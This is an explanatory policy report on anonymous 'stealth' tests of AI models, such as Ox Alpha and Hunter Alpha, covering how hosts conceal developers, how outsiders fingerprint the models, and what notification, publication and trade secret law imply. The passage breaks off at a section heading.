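# Stealth testing of frontier AI models: public disclosure, commercial secrecy and the rules on release

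## What is stealth testing, and what would a release-policy body have to decide?

On 20 August 2026, a language model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use AI models from many companies. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), described the maker only as a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous. Six days later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the model under its own name as GLM-5.3-Flash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026).

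This was a stealth test, in which the public can use an unreleased model without being told its developer or real identity. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, here Z.ai. The host platform is the site or service through which the public reaches another organisation's model, here OpenRouter. The reveal is when the developer's name becomes official. The practice is common enough that, while Ox Alpha's origin was still unknown, Hindustan Times could name ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba as companies that had launched models in 2026 without at first claiming them.

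A developer can identify itself as the maker of an anonymous model before formally launching it. On 30 November 2026, the Shanghai start-up StepFun said it had made HungerG, an anonymous model that had reached the top three by weekly use on the coding platform OpenCode. StepFun described HungerG as an early test version of Step 5, which it had not yet launched, and withheld the technical specifications until the launch, according to City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG' Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch*.

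Much of the policy debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Several laws define them by the computing power used in training, and a stealth model can fall well below the threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters (the adjustable values used in each answer) and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of data. A common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶, about thirty times higher. A rule written only for frontier models in that sense could therefore miss the test described above, while a rule for all models would cover a great many small ones.

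Developers usually publish a system card with a major release, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. It covers the training data, tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, an assessment of the model's own tendency to misbehave, and the reasoning behind the release decision. An anonymous developer could hardly publish such a document without revealing its identity.

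### Four ways an unreleased model meets the public

| Route | What the user knows | Who can try the model | Stealth test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena entry under a code name | The code name, after voting | Any visitor | Yes |
| Anonymous marketplace listing | The code name and whatever specifications the provider gives out | Any customer of the marketplace | Yes |
| Silent trial inside an existing product | The product's name, but not which model is behind it | Users whom the company picks, often without their knowledge | Yes |
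| Named preview with restricted access | The model's name and its developer | Partners whom the developer has vetted | No |

An arena is a public site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote, and the votes produce a ranking. The best-known one, called Arena, hides every model's name until the user has voted, which is ordinary blinding to keep brand loyalty from influencing the vote. The secrecy begins after the vote, when the site shows a released model's real name but only a code name for an unreleased one. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site adds the unreleased model under a unique label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it sooner, shares the results privately with the developer and then removes the model. An almost identical version of the policy existed by April 2024, when Simon Willison (2024),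 a programmer and blogger, quoted it.

Arena keeps unreleased models off its public leaderboard, but other arenas include them. In April 2026 a model called HappyHorse, with no named developer, took first place in the video arena of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Alibaba said some days later that it was the developer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026).

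Testing on a marketplace is closer to ordinary use, since programmers can connect the model to their own tools and give it real work. 极客公园 lists three such models from early 2026 besides Ox Alpha: Pony Alpha (an early version of Z.ai's GLM-5), Hunter Alpha (from Xiaomi) and Elephant Alpha (from Ant Group's Inclusion AI). OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* defines stealth models as those that a provider offers anonymously, free and for a limited period. The provider may have developed the model or may only hold a licence to it. A release-policy body that required disclosure of the name behind a listing would therefore have to specify whether it meant the provider or the developer.

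The two host platforms use different notions of release. Arena treats a model as unreleased if its weights (the trained values) are not open and no public service or programming interface offers it. Read literally, this means a model already on a marketplace does not count as unreleased, even if it is listed under a code name. OpenRouter gives Ox Alpha's release date as 20 August, the first day of the anonymous listing.

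In a silent trial, the company keeps the familiar product and changes the model behind it. The best-confirmed case involves a partner's product rather than the developer's own. In March 2023, just after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the preview of its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

It is less clear which models Microsoft tested in an earlier trial in India. Semafor reported in 2023 that Microsoft had not initially revealed that it tested its chatbot there. The company then said that the testing had begun in late 2020, with a chat feature based on earlier models. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself on Indian Bing users in 2022 without their knowledge. Both accounts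 can be true, because the trial could have begun with older models and moved to GPT-4 later. The GPT-4 claim is based on the magazine's interviews and on internal documents, and Microsoft's 2023 statement does not confirm it.

Outsiders usually learn even less about trials inside a developer's own product. In June 2026, users who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro in ChatGPT claimed that some accounts were quietly receiving a newer model. Digital Today could report this only as a suspicion.

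A silent trial counts as stealth even though users can see the company's name, because the company hides the model's identity and users may not know they are in a test. It is also the hardest of the four to define. Companies routinely show a changed version of a product to a fraction of users and compare the results, and few people would call every adjusted instruction an unreleased model. A body that wanted to cover silent trials would have to decide how large a change makes a new model. It would also have to distinguish silent trials from switching between public models. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the service can switch models from one message to the next and that users can find out which one is active by asking.

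Named previews with restricted access differ from stealth tests because anyone can learn the model's name and maker. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview a "gated research preview" and offered it to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. More recently, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon at first only to selected cybersecurity workers, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). Xataka complains that outsiders can hardly check the results Google published for a model they cannot use. Anyone can test a stealth model on a marketplace, but they cannot be sure who made it.

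### Notification, publication and approval

People who call for a developer to "disclose" a model to the government may mean any of three things: notification, publication or approval. Notification means telling an authority that a model exists or is about to be released. The authority may keep this information confidential, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a response. Publication means making facts about the model public, which doesn't require an authority. Approval means that the developer can't release the model until someone with the power to refuse has agreed.

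Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer can give government organisations early access and inform the public while keeping control of the release decision. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. It then decided for itself not to make the model generally available. It still published the system card, the first time it had done so for a model without a general commercial release.

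A duty to notify can become a need for approval in practice. If an office learns of a model in advance and has some other power to stop it, developers may need its agreement even without a formal licensing system. That power need not come from an AI safety law. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls, according to Xataka. Because the suspension came after launch, it is evidence that a government can halt a model, but not that developers must ask permission before release.

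Developers can also notify a release-policy body while keeping their secret from rivals, and existing stealth tests already depend on this kind of confidentiality. OpenRouter's licence agreement lets it withhold a provider's name and origin from users if the provider asks, so a developer that uses the scheme has trusted at least one outside company with its secret. Patent offices similarly keep applications confidential, in most countries for 18 months after the first filing.

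A report to a regulator creates one more place from which the name could leak. How much that matters depends on details such as whether public-records law exempts the filing and how many officials see it. A Chinese developer might also distrust an American office, or an American developer a Chinese one, whatever the statute promised. These are reasons to design a filing carefully, but they don't determine whether anyone should require one.

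### The four choices inside "disclosure"

A demand that developers disclose their stealth tests is incomplete unless it specifies what they must disclose, to whom, when, and in how much detail.

A model's existence, its maker, its abilities and how its developer built it are separate facts, and companies already disclose them in different combinations. Hunter Alpha appeared with a stated size of one trillion parameters while its maker stayed unknown, as NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* reported. StepFun gave no parameter count for HungerG. Anthropic named itself as the maker of Mythos Preview and described the model's abilities at length, but it described the training data only in general terms, as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. One fact can also hint at another, though the hint may mislead. Some users took Hunter Alpha's knowledge cutoff, the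 date at which its training data ended, as a sign that it came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the maker was Xiaomi.

A developer could disclose information about a stealth model to a few employees of the host platform, to government testers and vetted partners, or to everyone. Users have their own stake, because OpenRouter passes what they write to a provider whose name they may not learn. They might reasonably want to know who holds their text without caring how the model works, while a regulator might be interested only in how it works.

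Whether a disclosure counts as late depends on which event it is measured from. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using an early version on 24 February, but the model had not yet been generally released. Arena already sets a deadline for developers that want a leaderboard score before release. They must publicly commit to opening the model within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena takes the score down if they miss the deadline.

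Disclosures range in detail from the few short paragraphs of Ox Alpha's listing to the 240-odd pages on Mythos Preview. A name, a date and a contact might be enough for an official who needs to know whom to call after an accident, but one who had to judge beforehand whether the model was dangerous would need test results and probably access to the model.

### Who could decide, and with what power

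A release-policy body is any regulator, industry body or company committee that decides how and when models may be released and what their developers must disclose about them. No such body appears to have an explicit mandate to oversee stealth tests, but several kinds have some of the powers needed to do so.

A committee inside a company can stop a model before anyone outside sees it, provided that the company submits the model and follows the committee's decision. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before "their first release or downstream deployment", and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed. But according to *The New Yorker*, as relayed by Madhyamam Online, Microsoft bypassed the board when it tested GPT-4 in India, against OpenAI's advice. Both accounts could be true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4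 before its 2023 launch but not before the 2022 trial. If the *New Yorker* account is right, the board had no power over a partner that didn't treat a live trial as a release.

An industry body has only the authority its members give it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could write a common standard for anonymous previews, but it could not bind a company that had not joined.

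Host platforms are more directly involved in stealth tests. OpenRouter can remove a stealth model at its sole discretion and without notice. Arena sets the terms on which a model tested under a code name may later appear in its rankings. But each host controls only its own site, and a developer that dislikes one host's terms can look for another. There are other hosts, such as the coding platforms OpenCode and Qoder, where HungerG made its debut. Hosts also have a commercial interest in keeping developers content. Arena sells evaluations to AI laboratories, among other customers, according to its *FAQ*.

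Governments can compel developers to disclose information about a model or to withdraw it. In California and New York, state officials can seek penalties against a large developer that fails to publish the transparency report required at deployment, though neither state requires a permit before release. The US federal government has export controls, which forced two models off the market in June 2026. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine the developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model. How far any of these powers applies to a stealth test depends largely on whether the test counts as deployment, or as placing a model on the market, and each law defines this differently.

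## How do anonymous previews work, and how long does anonymity last?

The most detailed inside account of a marketplace test concerns Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, two models that OpenAI tested through OpenRouter in April 2025. Tovan, from OpenRouter, gave the account in an episode of *Office Hours* (2025), a video series by Roo Code, which makes a coding assistant. Roo Code's blog post *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) gives the details.

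### From agreement to reveal

The test began with a private offer from OpenAI to OpenRouter. After getting the go-ahead, OpenRouter had about 24 hours to find everything in its service that might identify OpenAI. The models' code names came from an internal brainstorm, allegedly with some help from GPT-4.5.

OpenRouter spent the 24 hours disguising the models' origin. A program that calls a model receives an ID with each response and an error message when a request fails, and providers format these differently. OpenAI's IDs begin with "chatcmpl-", which would have identified the provider immediately, so OpenRouter changed the IDs and the format of the errors. Knowledgeable users still recognised how the models split text into tokens and the format in which they asked to use outside tools, and said so on Twitter. Tovan said OpenRouter had expected this. The disguise only had to prevent casual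 users from identifying the models during a two-week trial.

A model can also name its maker in conversation. To prevent this, a service can add instructions to the system prompt, the hidden text that comes before the user's words. Roo Code (2025) announced in its release notes for 2 December that its tool would instruct any model tagged "stealth" to keep its vendor confidential. When Reuters asked Hunter Alpha who had created it, the chatbot replied that it knew only its name, its size and how much text it could handle at once, according to the agency's report carried by TechCentral.

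Hosts then offer the model for free. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that OpenCode promised a week of nearly unlimited use and advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day, while OpenRouter told users that its free access would end after four days. Meanwhile, the developer collects real prompts, on data terms that differ between hosts.

Users start benchmarking straight away, and their first results can mislead. Ben Davis, an independent developer, ran Ox Alpha on ten software tasks. It scored 80%, well above several leading named models, but he warned that the sample was small. When he ran the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as a middle setting of GPT-5.6-sol, one of the models it had seemed to beat. 极客公园 reported that another tester, Serafim Batzoglou, had to call the model 551 times to get 87 usable results. He couldn't tell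 whether the empty answers and errors came from the model or from its connection through OpenRouter.

When a test ends, either the developer says the model is its own or the listing disappears. Five hours after Z.ai told Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was its model, OpenRouter's catalogue listed GLM-5.3-Flash as a paid model, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). OpenRouter keeps the anonymous page, adds the developer's name and directs users to the paid version. The two versions may differ, since developers often describe the anonymous model as an early version of the one they release.

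### The tests of 2026

| Code name and host | First available | Officially named | Days anonymous | Developer and released model | Reported use while anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha, OpenRouter | February | Five days later | 5 | Z.ai, GLM-5 | – |
| Hunter Alpha, OpenRouter | 11 March | Between 18 and 31 March | 7 to 20 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | – |
| HappyHorse, Artificial Analysis video arena | April | Some days later | A few | Alibaba, HappyHorse | First place in the arena |
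| Elephant Alpha, OpenRouter | 13 April | Later in April | 17 at most | Ant Group's Inclusion AI, Ling-2.6-flash | – |
| Ox Alpha, OpenRouter and OpenCode | 20 August | 26 August | 6 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | 62 trillion tokens |
| Union Alpha, OpenRouter and OpenCode | 16 September | Date unknown | Unknown | Unbiased, Pareto | More than 100 billion tokens early on |
| Space Bunny, OpenRouter and OpenCode | By 24 September | 19 October | At least 25 | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | More than 200 trillion tokens |
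| Crouton Alpha, OpenRouter | 3 November | Still unnamed on 8 November | At least 5 | Unknown | – |

Some of the dates are approximate. TechCentral reported on 18 March that nobody had identified Hunter Alpha's maker, and 极客公园 says Xiaomi claimed the model that same month. Elephant Alpha's starting date comes from BestHub's *Elephant Alpha*, and 极客公园 gives only the month of the reveal. The table omits StepFun's HungerG because its starting date is unclear.

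The traffic figures for Ox Alpha differ because they cover different hosts. News Anyway reports about 23 trillion tokens in six days on OpenRouter, roughly 2.3 times the volume of the marketplace's next-biggest launch. Exame's *O misterioso modelo de IA da China que roda em chips chineses* (2026) gives 62 trillion for OpenRouter and OpenCode together, which would mean OpenCode handled well over half. The two hosts together averaged about 10 trillion tokens a day, a tenth of the capacity OpenCode had advertised.

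Space Bunny was used even more. OpenCode alone recorded 6.8 trillion tokens for it on 24 September, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026), and IT之家's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 上线* gives a total of more than 200 trillion before the reveal. But free, code-named models don't always attract heavy use. Union Alpha was also free on the same two hosts, yet OpenRouter reported only about 2 billion tokens on its first day, according to 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*.

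Chinese companies made most of these models, though 极客公园 names OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia among earlier users of OpenRouter's scheme. No large US laboratory has claimed any of the models in the table. Since September, the known developers have been MiniMax, StepFun and Unbiased. Crouton Alpha could still turn out to be American. OpenRouter describes it on its *Stealth* page only as a lightweight model for coding and other agentic work.

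### How outsiders traced Ox Alpha

Fingerprinting means inferring which model is behind a service from technical traces. Ox Alpha left several such traces. Davis published his tests on 21 August, one day after the model appeared, and said he was "99% sure" it belonged to Z.ai's GLM-5 series. The details below are from 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*.

Davis began with token counts. Each family of models has a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and two different tokenizers will usually cut the same passage into different numbers of tokens. Model services normally report the count, so an outsider can send the same prompts to the unknown model and to known ones and compare the counts. Davis sent 25 different prompts, and Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 tokens higher than that of GLM-5.3, a text model Z.ai had released on 14 August. A fixed difference suggests that both models use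 the same vocabulary and that the service was adding the same hidden text to every prompt.

Davis's strongest evidence came from video. A model that accepts video must also turn it into tokens, and its designers choose how many frames to sample and how finely to represent each one. In four controlled clips, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model. For both, the count was about 147 tokens per second of video, varied with the resolution of the frames, and did not depend on the clip's frame rate. Models from Xiaomi and Alibaba and an older GLM model behaved differently. Ox Alpha also did not accept audio, and neither did Z.ai's video model. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 did, which counted against Xiaomi, the main rival candidate.

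Error messages also suggested a link between Ox Alpha and GLM models. IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* relays an analysis of 22 August that found Ox Alpha and GLM models shared an error code, 1214, and had similar stack traces, the technical logs that a program prints when it fails. Some other errors were less useful for identifying the model, because users had seen them in both GLM and Alibaba's Qwen models.

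A second developer, known as unclecode, built a tool that sends nine probes to an anonymous service and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. The best candidate from any other laboratory matched at most two of the token counts. He warned that a match showed "shared infrastructure, not identity", since a laboratory can run two different models on the same system.

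People were still arguing publicly about who had made the model. One reading of the tokenizer pointed to an OpenAI encoding, and another analysis suggested Microsoft's MAI family. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people had lost confidence in every theory by the weekend.

Z.ai's confirmation showed that Davis was right about the developer but wrong about the model. Ox Alpha produced text at nearly the same speed as GLM-5V-Turbo, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, so he guessed that the two were about the same size. He also thought Ox Alpha looked like Z.ai's next generation. It was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token, both less than half his estimates. Fingerprints had identified the model's family but not its size or how new it was. An official would need those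 facts to tell whether a stealth model crossed a legal threshold for size or computing power.

### The false trail to DeepSeek

Hunter Alpha had prompted similar speculation in March, when the most popular guess, DeepSeek, was wrong. The model described itself as Chinese and had the same knowledge cutoff as DeepSeek's own chatbot. Its advertised size and its ability to handle a million tokens at once also matched Chinese media reports about DeepSeek's forthcoming V4, which was expected as early as April. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, told Reuters that the model's style of reasoning was probably the strongest signal, because it would be hard to disguise.

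Several laboratories can share all of these features. They buy or collect much of the same data, aim at the same specifications and learn from one another's outputs, so a similar style or cutoff date is only weak evidence of which laboratory made a model. The advertised size was even weaker evidence, because the anonymous provider had supplied it.

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmarks, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems and showed different architectural patterns. He was right, though the difference in tokens alone would not have proved it, since a laboratory can change its tokenizer between generations.

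Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) offered another theory, that the model came from Z.ai, then still widely known as Zhipu, citing an earlier release from the same anonymous provider account. But the account gave no indication of who made the model, because OpenRouter lists models from unrelated companies under the same provider name, "Stealth". Its page for Ox Alpha now shows Z.ai's model beside models from MiniMax and Unbiased.

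The guesses about Union Alpha were wrong for much the same reasons. Some users thought it wrote like a GPT model, and others put it in the GLM family because it performed about as well as GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenRouter later named the developer as Unbiased. People tend to attribute an anonymous model to a well-known laboratory when they compare it only with models from such laboratories.

### How accurate is identification through an API?

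Researchers have tested these methods more systematically through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The methods' accuracy depends heavily on whether the right answer is already in the reference set.

*DistDNA* (2026) reports some of the best figures for identifying a service from its answers. Its method builds a fingerprint for each service from repeated answers to 20 prompts, then tries to match new answers to the stored fingerprints. With 106 services, it correctly identified 208 of 212 new samples (98%). All the samples came from services whose fingerprints were already stored. An unreleased model has no stored fingerprint, so a method like this could at best match it to a close relative.

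*One Token Is Enough* (2026) includes a test that is closer to the problem of identifying a stealth model. It repeatedly asked 165 models on OpenRouter for one-token answers and recorded how often each model gave each answer. It then treated each model in turn as unknown and tried to identify its family by comparing its answer frequencies with those of the other models. This worked for 59.5% of the models, against 18.4% by chance, so the method is clearly useful but names the wrong family about four times in ten.

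The same method does better at checking whether a service is running the model it claims to run. The error rate was 7.3% at the setting where the test accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine models. A shorter check uses about a hundred queries, each with a one-token answer, and keeps the error rate below 11%. After a reveal, this could help a user or regulator check whether the model now on sale matches the one the public tested. But someone would have to record the fingerprint while the anonymous listing was still up.

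Token counts did much to expose Ox Alpha, but they are less reliable in general. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it. On fresh examples, with the thresholds fixed beforehand, it could judge only half of the cases, and among those it identified only half of the related pairs. The study concludes that matching counts are good evidence that two services split text and wrap requests in the same way, but don't reliably show that two models belong to the same family. A laboratory also can't use a mismatch to rule out a link, because the test missed so many related pairs. The Ox Alpha attribution was convincing because the text counts, the video counts and the error codes all agreed, which was unlikely to happen by accident.

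*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that methods for identifying a model are far more reliable when they can inspect its weights than when they see only its answers, because answers vary from one request to the next. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a technique that trains a model to give a fixed response to a secret prompt, so that its owner can later prove ownership. A developer could use this to identify itself to an official in confidence, without giving the public any new clue.

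### How long the secret lasted

Official confirmation came within a week for Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha, and took at most 20 days for Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha. The longest wait with a known end was 25 to 28 days, for Space Bunny. MiniMax claimed that model on 19 October with a short video (陈, 2026, *MiniMax认领Space Bunny，M3.1 Flash即将正式发布*).

Outsiders guessed the developers correctly well before official confirmation. Davis linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai in a day, five days before the company confirmed it. The newspaper that reported MiniMax's claim had run a headline on 28 September, three weeks before the official answer, saying that tests suggested MiniMax was behind Space Bunny. Users also worked out the source of OpenAI's two models despite OpenRouter's efforts to hide it. A competitor that follows these discussions may therefore learn the likely developer within days, which makes secrecy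 less useful from then on.

Ordinary users gain less from a good guess because they can't tell it from a bad one. In the first days of each test, engineers supported both the correct theory about Ox Alpha and the false one about Hunter Alpha, and both theories named a well-known Chinese laboratory that was expected to release something soon. A company deciding on 22 August whether to send its code to Ox Alpha had the word of one developer who was nearly certain who had made it, and rival analyses that pointed to Microsoft. Only Z.ai or a host could confirm who had made the model, and they did not do so until 26 August.

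All these durations come from tests that ended with a reveal, so they probably understate how long anonymity lasts. A developer that dislikes its results can withdraw the model without claiming it, and the public may never learn who made it. Meta's private variants on Arena show how many models a developer may try out in this way. A rule that gave developers 30 days to identify themselves would not have shortened any of the completed tests with known dates. It would mainly affect models that developers withdraw and never claim.

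## What do developers gain from secrecy, and which gains deserve protection?

Developers have said little about why they run stealth tests, and most published explanations come from journalists and host platforms. Secrecy has six main possible benefits for developers. Five depend on keeping particular facts from particular people, and none requires hiding information from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

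| Claimed gain | What must stay hidden | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement free of brand bias | The developer's name | People rating the model, until they have rated it |
| Real work and heavy traffic | Nothing | – |
| Room to fail quietly | The developer's name, permanently if the model fails | Customers, investors and the press |
| Surprise against rivals | The model's existence, abilities and launch date | Rival developers |
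| Less time for rivals to copy the model | Its design and its answers | Rival developers |
| Publicity from the mystery | The developer's name | Users and the press, until the reveal |

### Blind judgement, real work and quiet failure

According to 极客公园, OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah said the Quasar Alpha test was a way to see how people would use and rate a model without knowing who made it. A famous name can bias users, since some will give a model from a company they like several more chances and others won't try one from a company they dislike.

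How long the developer's name must stay hidden depends on the host. In an arena, users vote before they see any name, so naming the developer afterwards can't affect that vote, though it may help people recognise the model's style later. On a marketplace, users see the code name while they use the model, so the developer has to stay anonymous for the whole trial.

Even then, the trial is only partly blind. Users know that the model is free and anonymous, and they soon start guessing who made it. One Reddit user quoted by NDTV doubted that Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek because it seemed no better than Llama 3, a much older model from Meta. That user was judging the model against DeepSeek's reputation, although DeepSeek hadn't made it. Testers sometimes guess correctly, as they did with Ox Alpha within a day.

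Anonymity is much less useful for tests on real work. A developer wants to know whether its model stalls in a large codebase, misuses tools, drifts from the goal of a long task or fails at peak hours. The free period also shows who might buy the model and what they might pay. A preview under the developer's own name can provide all of this information and may attract a better range of users. 极客公园 relays a complaint from Reddit that companies can hardly evaluate an anonymous model, because their code and business data need compliance checks and the model may be gone before these finish.

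Failing quietly, by contrast, does require anonymity. NDTV suggests that developers fix problems before attaching their names because a flawed launch can harm a company's reputation. Hindustan Times suggests that anonymity gives companies more freedom to experiment. Neither outlet quotes a developer saying so, but the motive is plausible. The public also benefits if anonymity leads developers to test more before launch.

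A developer can escape attention for a model's failures by withdrawing the model without ever claiming it. That anonymity is reasonable if the model writes clumsy code, since outsiders don't need to know who made it, but not if it deletes a user's files or exposes their data, because the user then needs to know whom to hold responsible.

### Surprise, copying and publicity

To surprise its rivals completely, a developer must hide that a model exists, what it can do and when it will launch. A stealth test reveals the first two, since rivals can benchmark the model on the first day. The name and the launch date stay hidden, which may stop a rival from timing its own launch or price cut to match. A developer that cares mainly about surprise would do better to test with a few partners under confidentiality agreements.

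Rivals can copy a model in two ways. They can copy its design if they find out its architecture, training data and training methods. They can also distil it by training their own model on its answers, which they can do almost as well without knowing who developed it.

Free anonymous access, such as OpenCode's nearly unlimited offer of Ox Alpha, therefore makes distillation easier. A developer worried about distillation has good reason to delay access, limit requests or hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Hiding its own name helps only if this makes rivals overlook the model, and they are unlikely to overlook one that does well on benchmarks. The same worry is a better argument against rules that would make developers publish their training methods early, because those methods could help a rival directly.

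Publicity depends on anonymity more directly than any other gain does, because the mystery ends when the developer gives its name. 极客公园 argues that, on the right platform, anonymity becomes a form of marketing. HappyHorse attracted attention this way when it overtook ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 in the video arena. Hindustan Times reported that Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, publicly called Ox Alpha "very impressive".

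The publicity may matter most to companies that foreign programmers have heard of but never tried. A code name and free access can persuade people to try a model they would have ignored under its real name. But the publicity isn't guaranteed, as Union Alpha's slow first day showed, and it takes up users' time because they have to work out whom they are dealing with.

### What trade secret law covers

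Only some of the information that companies prefer not to publish legally counts as a trade secret. Under the federal definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering and independent discovery, but not theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy.

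A model's design fits this definition well. Its weights and training methods are expensive to develop, and people who only send it prompts can't see them. Failed experiments may count too, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of US case law by a private body of legal experts, includes "negative" information, such as knowledge that a technique doesn't work.

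A fact is not a trade secret if anyone can readily learn it by examining a product on public sale or display. If learning it that way is difficult or costly, the owner is still protected against theft, but a person who works it out from a publicly available product isn't liable. On that principle, Ben Davis did nothing improper when he compared Ox Alpha's token counts with those of other models, leaving aside any terms of use he had accepted.

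Once a host lists a model, its existence is no longer secret, and users can measure many of its abilities. Whether the developer's name can be a trade secret is less clear. The Institute's 1939 version limited trade secrets to information that a business could use continuously. This excluded single events such as impending announcements, which nearly identical rules protected separately. The 1995 version has no such limit, so even a name that is valuable for only a week might qualify. But its value must be more than trivial, and the name must be difficult to obtain, which it hardly is if testers can work it out in a day.

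Trade secret law lets an owner act against people who wrongfully take, use or leak a secret, but it doesn't by itself entitle a developer to withhold facts from a regulator. Telling a regulator in confidence doesn't necessarily end the protection either, since the American Law Institute accepts that an owner can share a secret confidentially with employees, licensees and others. The California and New York laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but a developer would have a much better case for redacting its training methods than its own name.

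### When silence counts as bad news

Perhaps regulators could leave disclosure to the market, because developers with good news would publish it and customers would distrust developers that published nothing. Economists call this argument unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a precise version of it in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the argument and its weaknesses.

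Suppose four developers sell models that differ only in how well they resist misuse. The models are worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 a month to a customer. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it for free. If all four stay silent, the customer can't tell the models apart and pays the average, $70. The developer of the $100 model therefore does better by publishing its results. The other three models are worth $60 on average, so the developer of the $80 model publishes too. That leaves an average of $50, so the developer of the $60 model also publishes. The customer can then infer that the developer still silent has the $40 model.

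A modest cost stops this process halfway. If publishing costs $15, the developers of the two best models still publish. The developer of the $60 model would keep only $45 if it published, so it stays silent along with the developer of the $40 model, and the customer pays each of them $50. Dranove and Jin describe the general result that only sellers above some level of quality disclose when disclosure is costly. If cost is the only reason for silence, forcing everyone to disclose does more harm than good.

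Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for full unravelling. Disclosure must be free, and the market must know that the seller always has the information. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions, including that buyers all want the same thing, that quality lies on a single scale and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

Several of these assumptions don't hold in stealth tests. A developer may not yet know how well an early model works, which is one reason to test it, so its silence may mean only that it has no results. Users pay nothing, so they can't offer a lower price to a silent developer. They also don't know which developer is silent, so a developer can withdraw a poor model without claiming it and without harming its reputation.

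People may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who uses an anonymous model for six days gets little feedback about what its developer left out.

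The argument applies better to safety results than to names, because a name doesn't rank a model as better or worse. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that silence can be the safest choice when a speaker is unsure what the audience wants. A Chinese developer, for example, might expect its name to attract some customers and put off others, and so might hide it even if the model is excellent. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while restaurants somewhat below them did, to stand out from worse ones. So a regulator can't count on the market to force disclosure in stealth tests, and it shouldn't treat anonymity as a sign of a bad model.

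A developer that had to publish every result of an anonymous trial might measure less. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which sellers who must publish what they learn choose to learn less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. A rule that required only the developer's name and the dates of the test wouldn't create this problem, because the developer already knows both.

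### Does disclosure feed a race?

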